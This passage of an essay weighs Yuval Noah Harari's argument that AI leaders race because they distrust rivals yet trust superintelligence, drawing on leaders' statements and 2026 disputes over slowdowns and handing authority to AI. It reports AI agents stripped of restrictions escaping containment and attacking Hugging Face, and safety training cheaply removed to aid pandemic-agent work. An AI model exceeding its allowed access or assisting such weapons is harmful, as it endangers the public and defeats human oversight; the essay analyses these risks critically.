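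Harari's wider views are compatible with inspections. He told Sorkin that no rigid set of rules could cope with a technology nobody can predict, and that people need living institutions, with the best talent and technology, to spot problems and react to them. An inspectorate could be one such institution. He might add that governments must trust each other a little to sign a treaty and let foreign inspectors into their data centers. That is true, but they would need much less trust than he asks for, and it could grow as inspections went well. The disagreement is mostly about whether trust or inspection should come first. A government that waited for trust before it negotiated might wait too long, given how little time Harari thinks there is.

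### If the premise is wrong

The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the premise that the companies could build superintelligence at all. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, which is not a response to Harari, argues that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. Newport dismisses the companies' expectation that AI will invent the missing techniques as an idea futurists have repeated since the 1960s. His position was hard to defend by the autumn of 2026, when Cotra described progress as already rapid and seemingly speeding up. He may still be right that important ideas are missing, but he gives little reason to be sure they won't be found.

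Even if Newport is right, much of Harari's criticism still applies, because it concerns what leaders believe and do. People who trust a machine that will never exist can still cut corners to build it. Newport thinks this is already happening. He says that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way, and cites OpenAI experiments that led to attacks on the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. In his view, the companies took fairly ordinary AI agents, removed restrictions on them and failed to contain them, all to do well on a hacking test. The remedy would change, though, because Newport wants outside intervention to make the companies follow normal safety practices, which does not depend on the companies or their governments trusting each other.

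The physicist Michael Nielsen accepts that superintelligence may come but thinks people worry too much about whether it will obey. His *ASI existential risk* (2025) addresses the wider debate about AI and extinction, not the paradox of trust. "It is not control that fundamentally matters: it's the power conferred," he writes. He argues that an AI that understands the world deeply enough to cure diseases will also understand how to make new ones. Developers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but others can remove that training. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an openly available model much more helpful with pandemic agents.

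Nielsen also argues that alignment work speeds up the race. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers developed it partly for safety, but it also made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and that success helped start the race to superintelligence. If he is right, each step that makes it more reasonable for the leaders to trust their own AI also gives them more reason to race. He still wants developers to align the AI they build, but he thinks control is only part of making it safe. The rest would have to come from better governance and from defenses outside the AI companies.

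Nielsen's argument is a problem for Harari as well as for the leaders. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked people with sarin gas in the 1990s, had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and police found enough sarin to kill over four million people. Nielsen imagines such a group asking a superintelligence to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. Trust between Washington and Beijing would not stop the group from asking, and an AI that faithfully did what its users wanted would help them.

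## What AI leaders have said and done, up to December 2026

Harari has named companies but not the people who gave him either answer. But the heads of the largest AI companies often speak in public, and a lawsuit has exposed some of their private emails. Their statements and emails strongly support the first answer, that leaders race because they distrust their rivals, and give much less support to the second, that they could trust a superintelligence.

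### Leaders on their rivals

OpenAI began partly out of distrust. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, the laboratory run by Demis Hassabis. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder. He said that he and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could use artificial general intelligence to create a dictatorship, and that the company structure Musk wanted would let Musk become a dictator himself.

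The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They are better evidence than Harari's account because they have names and dates and were written privately. They also match his account closely, including the fear that the wrong person will end up ruling the world.

Musk later gave the first answer in public. In March 2023 he signed the same pause letter as Harari, and in July he launched an AI company, xAI. He said at the time that he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would build it in what he considered a good way.

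Hassabis has gone furthest in saying he would slow down if others did. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would support a pause if every other company and country also paused, and he said he thought so. He also spoke there with Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, in a session that the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos later carried. Amodei talked about curing cancer but also about "immense and grave risks", and Hassabis said the world after artificial general intelligence would be "uncharted territory". Both said they would prefer a slower pace.

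Amodei's explanation of why they could not slow down differs from Harari's version. Amodei was confident that he and Hassabis could work something out between them. But he said geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar speed, and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China so that American companies would have enough of a lead to slow down.

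So Amodei does not distrust all his rivals, but he says he lacks a way to enforce an agreement. His solution would make Harari's harder to achieve. A Chinese official who heard it would learn that the Americans intended to slow down only after China had fallen behind, and would have little reason to trust them.

In June 2026, Hassabis talked about a possible "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories and called for "smart regulation" that could keep pace with the technology, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), which hosted him. Regulation could bind companies that do not trust each other, but dealing with Amodei's worry about China would also require international rules.

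### Slowing down together

Several leaders moved closer to a joint slowdown during 2026. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis had publicly backed calls for greater caution. They were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then helps to build the next generation. By 16 September, the tech industry was split over whether to coordinate a slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

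Amodei asked the United States government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a court might treat an agreement to delay more capable AI as such a limit. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant sharing safety research, which does not require anyone to hold back a product and would be less legally risky than an agreement on the pace of development.

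On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI business, SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Harari says the companies cannot bring themselves to agree to slow down. Proof of a working agreement would be strong evidence against the first answer, but public support for a slowdown does not prove that anyone has agreed to one.

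The lawsuit also points to a legal obstacle that Harari leaves out. Two companies that trusted each other completely could still be taken to court for slowing down together. That risk may be part of the reason leaders say they can't slow down.

These moves show willingness to slow down more clearly than trust. A leader who offers to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until the others accept, and can make the offer sincerely while expecting them to refuse. The leaders Harari describes had always said they would prefer to slow down, so their saying so publicly does not change his argument much. Amodei's request for a waiver is somewhat better evidence of trust, because he would have little reason to ask permission for talks he expected his rivals to abuse. Stronger evidence would be a company holding back a model because it relied on a competitor's promise to do the same.

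### Leaders on trusting the AI

In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who had moved to Tsinghua University, signed it too. Harari mostly quotes Chinese and American developers as if they were of one mind, and in this case a prominent Chinese technologist did publicly agree with the Americans about the danger.

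The statement is hard to reconcile with a simple yes to Harari's question, but it doesn't rule one out, because a leader can believe both that AI might kill everyone and that his own company will find a way to prevent it.

OpenAI took roughly that position two months later, in July 2023, when it announced a "superalignment" team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. It admitted that nobody yet knew how to steer or control a superintelligent AI, but gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. The company was optimistic but did not guarantee success, which is very close to the "we think we can figure that out" that Harari reported at Santa Clara.

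OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This supports Harari's concern about the race, though not his summary of what leaders believe. OpenAI had said publicly that it did not yet know how to control superintelligence, and it kept racing after dissolving the team assigned to that problem.

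Other statements by named leaders are also more guarded than a yes:

- Altman said on OpenAI's podcast in June 2025 that people trust ChatGPT a great deal, and that AI "should be the tech that you don't trust that much". He was talking about a chatbot that makes things up, not about superintelligence.
- Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going really, really badly.
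- Musk put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10 to 20 percent in 2024. When he launched a new model in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it.
- Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote in November 2025 that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to the question of how to guarantee that a superintelligence would be safe.

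Suleyman's remark is the hardest to reconcile with Harari's argument, because the two men had apparently been asking much the same people much the same question. Harari reported that they answered yes, but Suleyman heard nothing that reassured him.

Harari and Suleyman may have been hearing the same thing. Someone who sees a 25 percent chance of disaster may well say yes if he has to answer yes or no, since he thinks a good outcome is more likely. Harari would take that answer as trust. Suleyman was asking for a guarantee, so the same person would tell him that nobody could give one. Leaders may also be more confident in private than in public, where regulators and customers are listening, but we don't need to assume this to explain the difference.

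Musk comes closest to giving a reason why a superintelligence would deserve trust. In 2023 he argued that an AI built to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because humans are an interesting part of it. This is a thin basis for trust, because an AI could find humans interesting and still confine them, as people do with animals in zoos.

Harari suggests judging the companies by their budgets. In *The next 50 years*, a talk that was circulating as a transcript by August 2026, he said that AI developers spend about 100 dollars on making AI more powerful for every dollar they spend on safety. He gave no source, and the figure depends heavily on how one classifies work that serves both purposes. Even if the figure is right, it would not show whether leaders trust their AI. They might spend little on safety because they trust it, or because they are terrified of losing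 to a rival despite distrusting it.

### The November 2026 dispute

In late November the leaders argued publicly about a question close to Harari's second one. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems and think that in many cases it should. They argue that refusing would be irrational once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, and they compare handing over authority to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer.

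This position is more careful than the one Harari attributes to AI leaders, because the AI has to earn trust first. The comparison with cars is weak, though, because a company can compare its cars' crashes over millions of trips with those of human drivers, but it can't run a country millions of times to see how often an AI ruins it. At Santa Clara, Harari made much the same objection to laboratory testing.

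Mills also collected past remarks by Amodei, who told *The New York Times* in February 2026 that people would really want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps using values derived from people. But he has also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

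Amodei's remark about weapons comes closest to combining Harari's two answers. In February, Amodei told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. But he was not saying that he trusted AI to decide whom to kill. Anthropic was then refusing to let the Pentagon use its models in such weapons because it said current systems were not reliable enough. The example suggests that leaders could end up relying on AI they don't trust because they trust their enemies even less. Harari's version of the paradox overlooks this danger.

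Amodei's competitors had been criticizing the idea of a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone there welcomed it. Musk repeated his old prediction that humans will be to superintelligence "like pet Labradors", which suggests that people will neither control it nor have much choice about trusting it.

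Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that neither efficiency nor security could ever justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He called handing government to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month, at a *New York Times* conference. Amodei said that letting an AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, was a different matter, and that his views on it were mixed. He wanted possible limits on how autonomously AI builds its successors.

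He did not address his earlier remarks, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out, and Axios stood by its report. His distinction explains some of those remarks. A person can let a machine decide when a car should brake, which is a life-critical task, without wanting the machine to govern. Distributing a society's resources is harder to describe as a task, although he had offered that only as one possibility.

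The distinction also leaves out what Harari fears most. Castro quotes him as saying that in five, ten or twenty years people may "just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science. That could happen through thousands of sensible decisions to let AI complete a task, without anyone voting to hand over power.

According to Mills, an old Anthropic slide that came out in litigation described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". This closely matches the idea Harari criticized in *The next 50 years*, where he accused Silicon Valley of promising to create a god that will also be our slave, and argued that it cannot be both. However, a slide from several years ago is poor evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe now, and the company told Mills that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

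The dispute may be better evidence about how the leaders see each other. Two months after the arguments over a joint slowdown, leaders who said similar things about AI still doubted each other's motives. Amodei and Altman both said humans should stay in control, and Castro suggested that their disagreement might be narrower than the rhetoric implied. Yet Amodei accused unnamed rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning, a phrase that also appears in the summary of Axios' follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). He said they repeated slogans about human control for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products as before. Suleyman agreed with him about the slogans.

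### Harari in 2026

Harari seems to have moved away from the two questions. At Davos in January, he compared AIs to immigrants and asked whether countries should recognize them as legal persons, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*. He developed both themes in May on Ezra Klein's podcast, in *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (Klein, 2026). A legal person can open a bank account, run a company and donate to politicians, and he thinks people will lose control once AIs can do these things without a human answerable for them.

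Harari still talked about trust, but mostly about the public's. He told Klein that people who believe conspiracy theories don't trust governments, newspapers or universities, yet do trust the algorithms that show them the theories. Trust, he said, "has shifted from humans to algorithms". This claim is easier to check than the one about AI leaders, because researchers can survey millions of users and observe what they read. It is also a different claim, since someone who scrolls through a feed every evening may never have thought about whether to trust the software behind it.

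In August Harari discussed the subject with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, who had recently interviewed Musk. He called trust the most important asset in the world, ahead of oil, money and chips, according to a Russian translation of the interview on the site InoSMI (2026). He also attacked the idea that an AI takeover is inevitable, and mocked Musk, the richest man in the world, for asking what he could possibly do about it. He thought it made no sense for Musk to expect AI to take over in ten years and still worry about a civil war in Britain in twenty.

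Inevitability is a different excuse from distrust. A leader who says he can't trust his competitors might act differently if someone showed that they were keeping an agreement, but one who thinks the outcome is inevitable has no reason to seek an agreement. Harari's response changed accordingly. According to a summary on the Taiwanese site cnyes, he urged voters to ask politicians before the American midterm elections whether they would slow the race. That puts outside pressure on the companies without requiring their leaders to trust each other.

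At the London event with Maria Ressa on 5 October, Harari opposed the race to superintelligence but not AI itself. According to The Nerve, he said that the people who know what the companies are developing "are really freaking out". In Beijing he had said that the leaders of AI development assured him they could trust AI. He may have been thinking of different people this time, or the same people may have become more frightened as their systems improved. Either way, his account of how insiders feel was now much closer to what AI leaders say in public.

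Harari still recommends his older remedy, but on a smaller scale. When asked in London what ordinary people could do, he advised them to join communities of real people they trust (Lin, 2026, *哈拉瑞倫敦談AI*). That may be good advice for someone who gets all their news from a feed, but it would do little to build trust between the US and Chinese governments.

On 18 November, Microsoft's magazine *The Humanist Review* published a conversation between Harari and Suleyman. The magazine's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026) describes it as a discussion of whether vastly greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend. The description does not mention trust or the AI race. Speaking to Klein, Harari had already praised Suleyman's writing for its warnings about AI that merely seems conscious. The pairing is odd given Harari's paradox of trust, because Suleyman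 is building superintelligence and has written that nobody can yet guarantee it will be safe.
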